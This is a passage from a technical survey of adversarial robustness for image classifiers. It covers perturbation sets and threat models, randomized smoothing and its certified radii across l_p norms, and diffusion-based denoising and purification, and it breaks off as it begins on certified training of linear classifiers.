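# Specified and unspecified perturbation sets in adversarial robustness: what a defence must know at training time and at test time

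## Perturbation sets and the points at which a defence can use them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. Adversarial examples are best known from image classifiers, but attackers can also use them against malware detectors, spam filters and language models. A defence is a method of building or running a model to prevent these wrong answers. Almost every defence assumes something about which changes the attacker can make. Some defences need that assumption each time the model makes a prediction, some need it only during training, and a few don't need it at all.

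Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the usual illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For one photograph, they worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. They then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that would increase the error. This step is about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and the altered copy looks the same as the original to a person. The network had labelled the original "panda" but, according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), it labelled the altered copy "gibbon".

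"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes adversarial examples to many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a model multiplies n input values by weights of average size m and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by εmn. An image has many input values, so the sum can change a lot even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

### The set and the error it defines

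Theorists specify what a defence should withstand by defining, for each input x, a perturbation set U(x) of inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. U(x) can be any nonempty set, but it is usually an l_p ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance of x, where p determines the measure of distance. The l_infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, the l_2 distance is Euclidean distance, and the l_1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

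These measures can rank the same perturbations differently by size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 1/255 gives an l_infinity distance of about 0.004, an l_2 distance of about 1.5 and an l_1 distance of about 590. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under all three measures. The single-value change is therefore about 250 times larger than the faint change to the whole image under l_infinity, but smaller under l_2.

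Given a set U, a classifier h and a distribution D of labelled examples (x, y), the robust error is

R_U(h) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

A classifier that is right on x and on all but one of a million allowed perturbations still counts as wrong on that example, because the attacker chooses the perturbation after looking at the classifier. Testing on random perturbations is therefore a poor measure of robustness. Training with random noise also gave little protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on images of handwritten digits. The noise kept each pixel within 0.25 of its original value, and they then attacked the networks with perturbations of the same size. The attack succeeded on 86.2% of the images for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

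The formula also compares h(z) with y, the label of the original input. This makes sense only if every input in U(x) has the same true class as x, which is an empirical assumption that needs checking. If U(x) contains only x, robust error is the ordinary error rate.

The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, can do and knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal might be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for example, only wants the detector to label malicious files as benign. The perturbation set U is part of the attacker's capabilities. Knowledge covers whether the attacker has the model's internal parameters or can only send it queries. Two defences can therefore use the same perturbation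 set but claim robustness against quite different attackers. This threat model covers attacks on a trained classifier. Attacks that tamper with the training data need a separate one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a defence against one kind of attack may not help against the other.

Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Their three-part list does not cover the separate question of what the defender knows about the attacker.

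### Some learning theory, on a line

Several results about that question come from learning theory, and a toy case can introduce the terms. Each input x is a single number, and the classifier returns 1 when x is at least some threshold t and 0 otherwise. The attacker can move x by up to r in either direction, so the perturbation set U(x) is the interval from x − r to x + r. The classifier makes a robust error on every example it gets wrong without any perturbation, and on every example close enough to t for the attacker to push it across.

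Suppose that all inputs with label 0 are at most 3, all inputs with label 1 are at least 5, and r is 0.5. The threshold 3.2 makes no ordinary errors, but the attacker can move an input at 3 up to 3.5 and change its predicted label. The threshold 4 makes no ordinary or robust errors. Theorists call this the realizable setting, meaning that some classifier in the class under consideration has zero robust error. If r is 1.5 instead, an input at 3 can reach 4.5 and an input at 5 can reach 3.5, so the two perturbation sets overlap. A classifier has to give the number 4 a single label, which will be wrong for one of the two original inputs. If such inputs occur with positive probability, no classifier can have zero robust error. In the agnostic setting, theorists don't assume that zero robust error is possible, and they ask only that the learner come close to the lowest robust error in the class.

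A learner here is a procedure that turns a training sample into a classifier. It is proper if it always returns a member of the given class and improper if it may return something else, usually a majority vote. A majority vote of three thresholds is the middle threshold, but a majority vote of intervals may not be an interval. For example, if three classifiers return 1 on the intervals from 0 to 3, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, their majority returns 1 on two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3.

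The last term is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0, so their VC dimension is 1. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. The VC dimension does not depend on the perturbation set.

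In ordinary learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a proper learner is enough. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) presents a proof that, for some classes of VC dimension 1 and certain perturbation sets, no proper learner can learn robustly, although improper learners can. This is why the theory often uses majority votes, as in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026).

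### What the defender has, and when

Most of this theory assumes that the learner knows the perturbation set. For example, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, state their results for a perturbation map "known to the learner". Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, asked how much of that knowledge a learner could do without, and began by classifying existing methods by when they use it.

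Some predictors need the perturbation set U at test time. For example, randomized smoothing classifies an input by adding random noise to many copies of it and returning the most common label, and the designer chooses the noise to suit U. Other methods use an explicit description of U, meaning one the algorithm can compute with, only during training. Certified training minimises a quantity that depends on U, but the trained network makes predictions without using U.

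In adversarial training, the learner calls an attack program, which searches for a perturbation that the current model misclassifies, and then trains on what the program finds. The training procedure itself contains no description of U, but as Montasser and colleagues concede, the set still has to be specified inside the attack program. A defender who wants a different set can therefore replace that program and keep the learner.

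At the far end, some learners have no access to a perturbation set in any form. Montasser's thesis includes one that takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen without restriction. The learner may abstain (return no label) on some of the test inputs. It makes few errors on the test batch and seldom abstains on inputs from the training distribution, but it can abstain on most of the test inputs if most of them are adversarial.

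*Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dai and Mittal, 2022) classifies learners by how well they know the true attack, rather than by the form in which they hold the perturbation set. A learner has full knowledge if it has a mathematical model of the true attack or can query that attack, and partial knowledge if it has only approximations. Smoothing, certified training and adversarial training all fall into the same category. The two schemes are distinct because a defender can have an exact formula for a perturbation set that does not match the true attack.

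### Training, prediction, and checking

A perturbation set can appear at three stages, which are easy to confuse because the same ball is often used in all of them. Training fixes the model's parameters. Prediction applies the model to a new input. In certification or evaluation, someone tries to establish how robust the model is, by proof or by attack.

A network trained with an l_infinity ball of radius 0.03 does not use that radius when it classifies a photograph. An analyst may later run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction on a given input. The verifier needs a perturbation set, but this can differ from the one used in training. The analyst can check the same network for radius 0.02, or for an l_2 ball, without changing its parameters. Smoothing does not separate prediction from verification in this way, because changing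 the noise can change the predictions.

Evaluating a defence requires a perturbation set even if the defence never used one. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, and that evaluators have to approximate the worst case because computing it exactly is usually intractable. An attack gives a lower bound on the robust error. If it finds misclassified perturbations for 40% of the test images, the robust error on the test images is at least 40%. A certificate gives an upper bound. If a verifier proves that half of the images are classified correctly under every perturbation in the set, the robust error is at most 50%. Both bounds apply to a particular set, so an attack from outside it does not refute them. For example, a perturbation that is small in l_infinity but larger than 1.5 in l_2 does not refute a claim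 of robustness up to an l_2 distance of 1.5, though it may still worry the defence's users.

The table compares the main families of defence at the three moments. It includes robust empirical risk minimisers, which are learners that return the classifier in their class with the fewest robust errors on the training sample.

| Defence family | Set used in training? | Set used in prediction? | Set used in certification or evaluation? |
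|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Usually, through noise added to the training inputs | Yes, through the choice of noise | Yes; the noise determines what a certificate can cover |
| Networks that take the perturbation level as an input | Yes, over a range of levels | In part: one number | Yes, in attacks at the assumed level and at others |
| Certified training | Yes, as an explicit description | No | Yes, in a proof for a stated set |
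| Robust empirical risk minimisers, and majority votes over them | Yes, as an explicit description | No | Yes, in a theorem that bounds robust error |
| Adversarial training | Only through an attack program | No | Yes, usually in attacks |
| Training on an approximate set | A substitute for the true set | No | Yes, ideally in attacks from outside the substitute |
| Abstention with a batch of test inputs | No | No | No; a theorem bounds errors and abstentions |

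The boundaries between the rows are less sharp than the table suggests. Theorists often treat adversarial training as an approximate implementation of robust empirical risk minimisation, which would move it up a row. But a real attack program can miss perturbations that the idealised minimiser would always account for.

The networks in the second row sit between smoothing and certified training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes one such network and tests it when the true threat level is unknown and the operator has to choose a fixed guess. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it kept strong performance under wrong guesses that substantially degraded networks trained separately for a single level. So a predictor can take the perturbation set as an input, and depend on it, even when the operator has no reliable value to supply.

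### Why l_p balls stand in for the real set

This matters mainly because defenders cannot write down the set they care about. For images, that set is something like "images that are indistinguishable to the human eye", as Montasser and colleagues put it, and it has no formula. Dai and Mittal say that the field lacks a good model of imperceptibility. Yet a method that needs an explicit U cannot run without one. Montasser and colleagues give this as part of the reason researchers settle for l_p balls.

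Goodfellow and colleagues gave a decent argument for the l_infinity ball. An 8-bit image discards all information below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than that, which the sensor or the file format would have erased. But this justifies only a very small ball. For handwritten digits they used a radius of 0.25, which is plainly visible, and argued that people can still read the digit because each pixel is roughly ink or no ink. This second argument is about what leaves the label unchanged rather than what the format can record. Neither argument gives a general rule for choosing the norm and the radius, and *From Approximation to Emergence* rightly calls them part of the modelling assumption.

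A small l_infinity ball also excludes many changes that a viewer would hardly notice. For example, rotating a photograph by two degrees moves sharp edges into neighbouring pixels, whose values may change by most of their range. The rotated image is then far outside any small l_infinity ball around the original.

Carlini and colleagues accept that l_p threat models are highly limited, but defend them as well defined enough to work on. They add that a model which fails on l_p balls will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. That holds whenever the realistic set contains the ball, since enlarging U(x) cannot lower the robust error, but it does not hold for every attacker. Someone who can only put stickers on a road sign cannot make a faint change to every pixel of the camera image, so most of the ball is out of reach, and the sticker itself lies well outside the ball. The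 robust error on the ball is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the robust error against stickers.

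## Predictors that use noise matched to the set at test time

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The noise reflects the assumed perturbation set, since its shape determines which kinds of perturbation the prediction can resist and its scale determines how large they can be. Diffusion purification also adds noise at test time, but then removes it with a generative model and classifies the resulting image once. It does not take a norm or radius as input, but the user still has to choose how much noise to add.

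### From noisy votes to a certified radius

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, usually a neural network. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x plus noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[ f(x + η) = c ], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input value.

The smoothed classifier's vote shares change gradually between two neighbouring images, even where the base classifier's answer changes abruptly, because the distributions of noisy copies around the two images largely overlap. If "panda" wins 90% of the votes at x, it must still win most of them a short distance away.

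Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first proof of this kind. Differential privacy is a way of adding noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their noise ensures that no perturbation up to a chosen size can raise a label's expected score above e^ε times its original value plus a small constant δ, where ε and δ measure the strength of the privacy guarantee. No such perturbation can change the prediction if the top label's expected score exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^ε)δ. Using this test, they certified 60% accuracy for Google's Inception network on ImageNet under l_2 perturbations up to 0.1.

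That guarantee was loose, meaning that the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the proof showed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every input within the l_2 distance

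R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the probability to its left.

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05. Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, so R = 0.25 × 2.93, or about 0.73. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker could change a single value by 0.73, or a hundred values by 0.073 each, without changing the prediction.

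The proof is based on the most fragile base classifier that could have these two probabilities. Its boundaries are flat and at right angles to the attacker's direction. It gives the winning label to everything up to 1.28 standard deviations from x in that direction, and the runner-up's label to everything beyond 1.64. As the attacker moves the input, the noise moves with it. The two labels tie when the input reaches the midpoint between the boundaries, at 1.46 standard deviations, which is again 0.73.

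Such a classifier fits the observed probabilities, so those probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that the perturbations Gaussian smoothing can certify form exactly an l_2 ball. A particular network may be more robust than its certificate guarantees, but proving this would take more information about the network.

### Training, voting and counting

The theorem assumes nothing about how the base classifier works, so smoothing suits networks too large for most other verifiers. But it only gives a useful radius if the network classifies noisy images correctly. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l_2 length of about 194, while the certified radius in the example is 0.73. A network trained only on clean photographs cannot be expected to classify such noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base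 classifier on images with the same Gaussian noise they used at test time. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that their certificates remain valid without noise in training, since the proof concerns only the noise at prediction, but their certified accuracy fell to nearly zero when they trained without it.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use separate procedures for predicting and certifying:

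1. To predict, the program classifies n noisy copies and counts the labels. If the leading label is far enough ahead of the second to pass a statistical test, the program returns it. Otherwise it abstains.
2. To certify, the program first guesses the winning label from a small sample, usually 100 copies. It then draws a much larger sample, usually 100,000, and computes a lower confidence bound on p_A. It sets p_B to 1 minus that bound, which is the worst case, and reports the radius. If the bound is not above one half, it abstains.

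Taking p_B as 1 − p_A reduces the radius in the example from 0.73 to 0.64, even if p_A is known perfectly. Estimating p_A from samples reduces it further, especially when there are few samples. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.897, which gives a radius of about 0.63. If 90 of 100 copies do, the bound is about 0.78 and the radius is about 0.38.

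Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, because the sample cannot rule out a small share of other labels. The certificate also has a failure probability, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.1%.

This makes certification much slower than prediction. On one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying an image took 110 seconds for ImageNet and 15 seconds for CIFAR-10, while predicting an ImageNet label from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, the program classified 65% of test images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. However, an attacker can use a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie, and the program will then often abstain even though the true majority hasn't changed.

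The table gives the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The next column gives the same classifier's accuracy without an attack, and the last gives the noise level that worked best for that radius.

| l_2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best σ |
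|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at smaller ones. The radii are also small. An l_2 distance of 1 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel value on the 8-bit scale, or 8 steps in each of a thousand pixel values.

### What the predictor has to know

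To predict, the program needs the base classifier, the shape and scale of the noise, the number of copies and a confidence level. It doesn't need the attacker's radius, and neither does certification, which outputs a radius instead of taking one as input. If the attacker is stronger than the designer expected, the program predicts in the same way, but fewer of its certified radii are large enough to cover the attack.

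Montasser and colleagues classify smoothing as a method that uses U at test time, and describe the noise as drawn from a distribution over U(x). This description is loose for Gaussian noise, since nearly all the noisy copies in the example lie hundreds of times further from x than the certified radius. The predictor needs only a noise distribution that somebody chose with a set in mind, whereas a learner that classifies a test input by searching for its possible originals needs the set itself.

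Based on the table above, a designer who expects an attacker's radius of 0.5 should use σ = 0.25, and one who expects a radius of 3 should use σ = 1. The second designer loses 23 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, with no benefit if the real attacker stays within 0.5. Lecuyer and colleagues scale the noise to a "construction attack bound", but let the operator choose a different threshold when checking the predictions.

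The operator needs an assumed attack radius to interpret a certificate, because the program sees only the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose this input gets a certificate of radius 0.63. If the attacker moved the original by less than 0.63, the original lies inside the certified ball and the program gives it the same label. If the attacker could have moved it by 2, the original may lie outside the ball and have a different label. A certificate shows only that the label is stable, so the label may still be wrong. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest that an application could act only on predictions with large enough certificates and send the rest to a person.

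Training can also use the attacker's set. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training to smoothing. Their attack searches within a chosen l_2 radius for a perturbation that fools the smoothed classifier, averaging over several noise samples to choose the direction of each step. They then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered image. On ImageNet this raised the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%, and on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58%.

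Salman and colleagues kept the certification method unchanged, so the whole gain came from a better base classifier. The certificates were noticeably weaker when they used ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier directly instead of the smoothed one. A larger training radius lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. After training, the predictor no longer uses that radius but still needs σ for every vote.

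### Different norms and different noise

Gaussian noise suits l_2 perturbations because it is spread equally in all directions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) shows that giving the noise the same shape as the attacker's ball is the wrong rule for other norms.

Their argument is easiest to see with noise that is uniform over some region S. When the attacker moves the input by v, the region also moves by v and covers a new part of the space. The vote can change only because of this new part. The best region of a given volume is therefore the one that keeps the new part smallest under the attacker's worst small move. For l_2 perturbations, this region is a ball. For l_1 it is a cube, although the l_1 ball itself is diamond-shaped. For l_infinity it is a rhombus in two dimensions, a twelve-sided solid in three, and in high dimensions a polytope so complicated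 that it is hard to sample from. Physicists call these shapes Wulff crystals, from the study of how crystals minimise their surface energy.

Uniform noise on a cube gives an l_1 certificate with a short proof. Suppose the noise in each value is uniform between −λ and λ, and the base classifier gives the winning label to a share p_A of the noisy copies. If the attacker changes a single value by r, a share r/(2λ) of the shifted cube lies outside the original one. Spreading the same l_1 budget over many values does not increase this share. In the worst case, the shift replaces copies that got the winning label with copies that don't, so p_A falls by r/(2λ). The winning label keeps its majority as long as p_A − r/(2λ) is above one half, so the certified l_1 radius is 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

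Uniform noise on the cube has the same variance as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 when λ = 0.87. At p_A = 0.8, this uniform noise certifies an l_1 radius of 0.52, compared with 0.42 for Gaussian noise. The two radii are equal at a p_A of about 0.93, and at p_A = 0.99 Gaussian noise certifies the larger radius, 1.16 compared with 0.85. This is consistent with the optimality theorem of Yang and colleagues, which covers only inputs where the top class barely has a majority and so doesn't establish that uniform noise is better for easy images.

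In their experiments, uniform noise from a cube still clearly outperformed the earlier l_1 method, which used Laplace noise (a sharply peaked distribution with long tails). They trained networks at a range of noise levels and took the best one for each l_1 radius. At radius 2, uniform noise gave a certified accuracy of 42% on ImageNet and 43% on CIFAR-10, compared with 26% and 16% for Laplace noise. Additional training for stable predictions under noise raised the results for uniform noise to 48% and 47%. For l_2, none of the alternatives they tried beat Gaussian noise.

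A defender who switches from defending against l_2 attacks to l_1 attacks therefore has a good reason to change the noise, and so retrain the base classifier, but doesn't have to. Every perturbation with an l_1 length below R also has an l_2 length below R, so an l_2 certificate already covers the l_1 ball of the same radius.

### What an l_2 certificate implies for l_infinity

The conversion to l_infinity gives a much smaller radius. An attacker who changes each of d input values by ε moves the input an l_2 distance of ε√d, so a certificate with l_2 radius R guarantees an l_infinity radius of only R/√d. For a general l_p norm with p ≥ 2, the guaranteed radius is R/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

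A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Dividing the example radius of 0.73 by √d gives 0.013, or 3.4 steps of an 8-bit pixel. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same radius shrinks to about half a step. Any change to an 8-bit image is at least one full step, so the certificate covers no changes unless the attacker can supply values in a finer format.

The conversion still works well for small images and small radii. In 2019, a converted l_2 certificate beat certificates designed for l_infinity on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues took the model with the best certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 0.435, which corresponds to an l_infinity radius of 2/255. Its certified accuracy at that radius was 68.2%. The best earlier figure they list was 63.8%, also from smoothing, and a method that trains networks directly for provable l_infinity robustness reached 63.6% with an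 ensemble.

The advantage is limited to small radii. A common l_infinity radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which corresponds to an l_2 radius of 1.74. At 1.75, the best certified accuracy among the models of Salman and colleagues was about 25%. On ImageNet, 8/255 corresponds to an l_2 radius of 12.2, but the largest radius they report is 3.5, where certified accuracy was 17%.

An l_2 certificate also guarantees little against stickers and similar attacks, which change a few values as much as the attacker likes. Changing k values from 0 to 1 gives an l_2 distance of √k, so the certified radius has to exceed 1 to cover even one such change. The certificate is seldom useful against rotations either, because they usually change the image by a large l_2 distance.

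### Would better noise help?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give natural guarantees for other norms. In 2020, three groups showed that such guarantees become harder to obtain for l_infinity as the number of input values grows.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise that is independent and identically distributed across input values. Its proof uses a base classifier that compares the sum of the input values with a threshold. An attacker who raises each of the d values by ε raises the sum by εd. The noise in different values partly cancels, so noise with standard deviation σ in each value has a standard deviation of only σ√d in the sum. The attack therefore grows relative to the noise in proportion to √d. Averaging over noise doesn't remove this accumulation of tiny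 changes, which Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

The largest l_infinity radius certifiable with such noise therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, a rate that Gaussian noise achieves. With the probabilities from the example, the bound of Kumar and colleagues implies that the best possible noise of this kind can certify less than twice the l_infinity radius that Gaussian noise certifies at the same σ.

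Uniform noise on a cube works very well against l_1 perturbations but badly against l_infinity ones. If the attacker shifts every value slightly, the shifted cube barely overlaps the original, because each of the d shifts removes a slice. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, uniform noise can't certify more than 0.15 of an 8-bit step against l_infinity perturbations, however confident the vote is, while the Gaussian certificate in the example covers 3.4 steps. Choosing noise for one norm can therefore greatly weaken the guarantee for another. Kumar and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10 that, at fixed σ, the shape of the noise hardly affected the base classifier's accuracy, so the difference comes more from the geometry of the certificate than from how well networks cope with each kind of noise.

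Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence and asked what noise distribution could protect every possible base classifier. If noisy versions of x and x + v are easy to tell apart, some classifier will separate them, and smoothing that classifier can give the two inputs different labels. The noise distribution must therefore stay nearly the same when shifted by any perturbation the attacker is allowed. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this forces the noise variance to grow in proportion to the input dimension d in at least 99% of the input values.

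Consider an image with 150,528 values, an l_infinity radius of 8/255, and a guarantee for every input where the top label leads by more than 50 percentage points. Under the bound from Blum and colleagues, the average noise needs a standard deviation of at least 0.61, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise would need about 18, which would make the image unrecognisable. Blum and colleagues call the Gaussian conversion "almost" optimal, which is true of how the noise grows with d, but their constants do not rule out much smaller noise.

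Yang and colleagues reached the same rate with a different argument that allows the noise to vary arbitrarily between inputs. They required only that the smoothed classifier can still distinguish some distant inputs. Their limit applies whenever the certificate uses only the label probabilities under noise. A certificate that uses more information about the base classifier can avoid this limit, and they mention one such method, though it is 100 times slower.

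The required noise may not swamp a high-resolution image, although Blum and colleagues conclude that it does. Cohen and colleagues observe that images in higher resolution tolerate more noise. If a photograph is enlarged by a factor of k on each side, averaging each block of k by k pixels recovers the original and divides the noise by k. The tolerable σ and √d therefore both grow by a factor of k, so the l_2 radius grows with the resolution while the l_infinity radius stays the same. For photographs whose extra pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, the limit thus implies an l_infinity radius that is small but doesn't shrink further as resolution increases. Blum and colleagues' conclusion seems right for inputs where every value carries separate information.

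### Denoising before the vote

With smoothing as Cohen and colleagues ran it, a defender who wants a new noise level has to train a new base classifier. Denoised smoothing avoids this by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary pre-trained classifier. The radius formula still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier f. In 2018, Lecuyer and colleagues had similarly placed a small noisy network in front of a pre-trained Inception rather than retrain all of it.

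More recent work uses diffusion models as denoisers. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time, so it can handle many noise levels, which are numbered as time steps. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, a 2025 paper on smoothing with diffusion denoisers, explains how to choose the time step that matches the smoothing noise. At time step t, the model's input should be an image multiplied by √a plus noise with variance 1 − a, where a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing adds noise with variance σ² to an unscaled image. The two match when (1 − a)/a = σ². For σ = 0.5, measured in the diffusion model's pixel units, a = 0.8. The defender looks up the corresponding time step, multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 and runs the denoiser from that step.

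The defender can now change σ without retraining by changing the time step. But the predictor still depends just as much on the noise level, and the denoiser adds computation to every vote. Removing the noise step by step takes a number of network passes proportional to the time step. If it took 100 passes per copy, a certificate based on 100,000 copies would need ten million passes.

Extra denoising steps do not always help either. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested several denoising schemes on 250 ImageNet images, with σ between 1.0 and 2.0 and a pre-trained classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. Denoising in many steps adds new randomness at each step, which makes the votes more variable. Denoising each noisy copy five times and taking a majority vote raised certified accuracy, because it widened the correct label's lead on easy images, where that label was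 already ahead. However, it takes five times as much computation, and it lowered accuracy without attack because the correct label fell further behind on images where it was already behind.

Using a single σ for all inputs is a compromise, as the ImageNet table showed. *Dual Randomized Smoothing: Beyond Global Noise Variance* (2025) is part of an effort to relax this restriction, and also builds its base classifiers from diffusion denoisers. Letting σ vary with the input takes some care because the formula of Cohen and colleagues compares the same noise at x and x + v, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can change the noise level by moving the input. Varying the noise doesn't avoid the dimension limit either, since the version of the limit by Yang and colleagues already allows for varying noise.

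### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) uses the same components in a defence without voting. Its method, DiffPure, adds noise to the test image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to overwhelm the attacker's perturbation so that the diffusion model restores the image without it. Because DiffPure doesn't count votes, it has no p_A from which to compute a certified radius.

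DiffPure is attractive when the perturbation set is unknown because its code contains no norm or radius, and neither the classifier nor the diffusion model has to train on attacks. Nie and colleagues reported that it outperformed adversarially trained networks against kinds of attack those networks had not seen in training.

But the method needs a noise level, and Nie and colleagues tuned it separately for each threat model. One level can't suit every attacker because some can move an image further than others. On CIFAR-10, an l_infinity attacker with a radius of 8/255 can move an image by an l_2 distance of up to 1.74, while a typical l_2 attacker can move it by up to 0.5. If the defender adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, the best possible test for telling noisy copies of the attacked image from noisy copies of the original would be right about 69% of the time for the l_2 attacker and 96%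 for the l_infinity attacker. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To hide both attacks equally well, the defender would need about three and a half times as much noise for the l_infinity attacker, which would also remove more of the image's content.

The calculation doesn't predict DiffPure's accuracy, because a real classifier is not the best possible test and the diffusion model may remove perturbations that the noise leaves detectable. It does show that choosing the noise level amounts to guessing the attacker's strength, even though the defender doesn't have to state that guess as a perturbation set.

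DiffPure is also hard to evaluate. A proper attack has to calculate how a change in the input affects the output through a long chain of denoising steps, and average over many draws of the noise. An attack that takes shortcuts in either will miss perturbations that exist and make the defence look better than it is. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used stronger attacks and measured lower robust accuracy than Nie and colleagues had reported. Croce and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-Time Defenses*, had already found the same pattern in a broader group of defences that adjust the input or the model at prediction time. None of the defences they examined significantly improved on a good fixed network, and some weakened the underlying network.

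A stronger attack can lower a smoothed classifier's measured accuracy, but not below its certified accuracy, except for the small probability that the sampling fails. DiffPure in its basic form has no such guarantee, so a stronger attack could lower its published accuracies by any amount.

Purifying an image in 100 denoising steps takes about as many network passes as a smoothing prediction from 100 noisy copies, but a diffusion network can be much larger than a classifier. The denoising steps must also run in sequence, whereas smoothing can process its copies in parallel. With either method, the defender must do this extra computation for every input, including the great majority that have not been attacked.

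## Training procedures with the set built in

A defender who uses the perturbation set only during training avoids extra computation at prediction, because the trained network classifies each input in a single pass. Certified training builds the set into the loss, Lipschitz networks build a norm into the architecture, and adversarial training specifies the set in the program that generates the attacks. Where the set is specified determines how much the defender has to redo for a different set.

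### The exact worst case for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the effect of the worst perturbation in an l_p ball. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier return the sign of w·x, which is the sum of the input values multiplied by the weights w. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker who can move the input by an l_p distance of up to ε can lower the margin to exactly

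y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The quantity ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. Against an l_infinity attacker it is the l_1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights), because the attacker can shift every value by ε in the harmful direction. Against an l_2 attacker it is the l_2 norm, because the best attack moves the input directly toward the decision boundary. Against an l_1 attacker it is the largest absolute weight, because the best attack uses the whole budget on the value with that weight. For n weights of average magnitude m, the l_infinity penalty is εmn, the quantity Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples.

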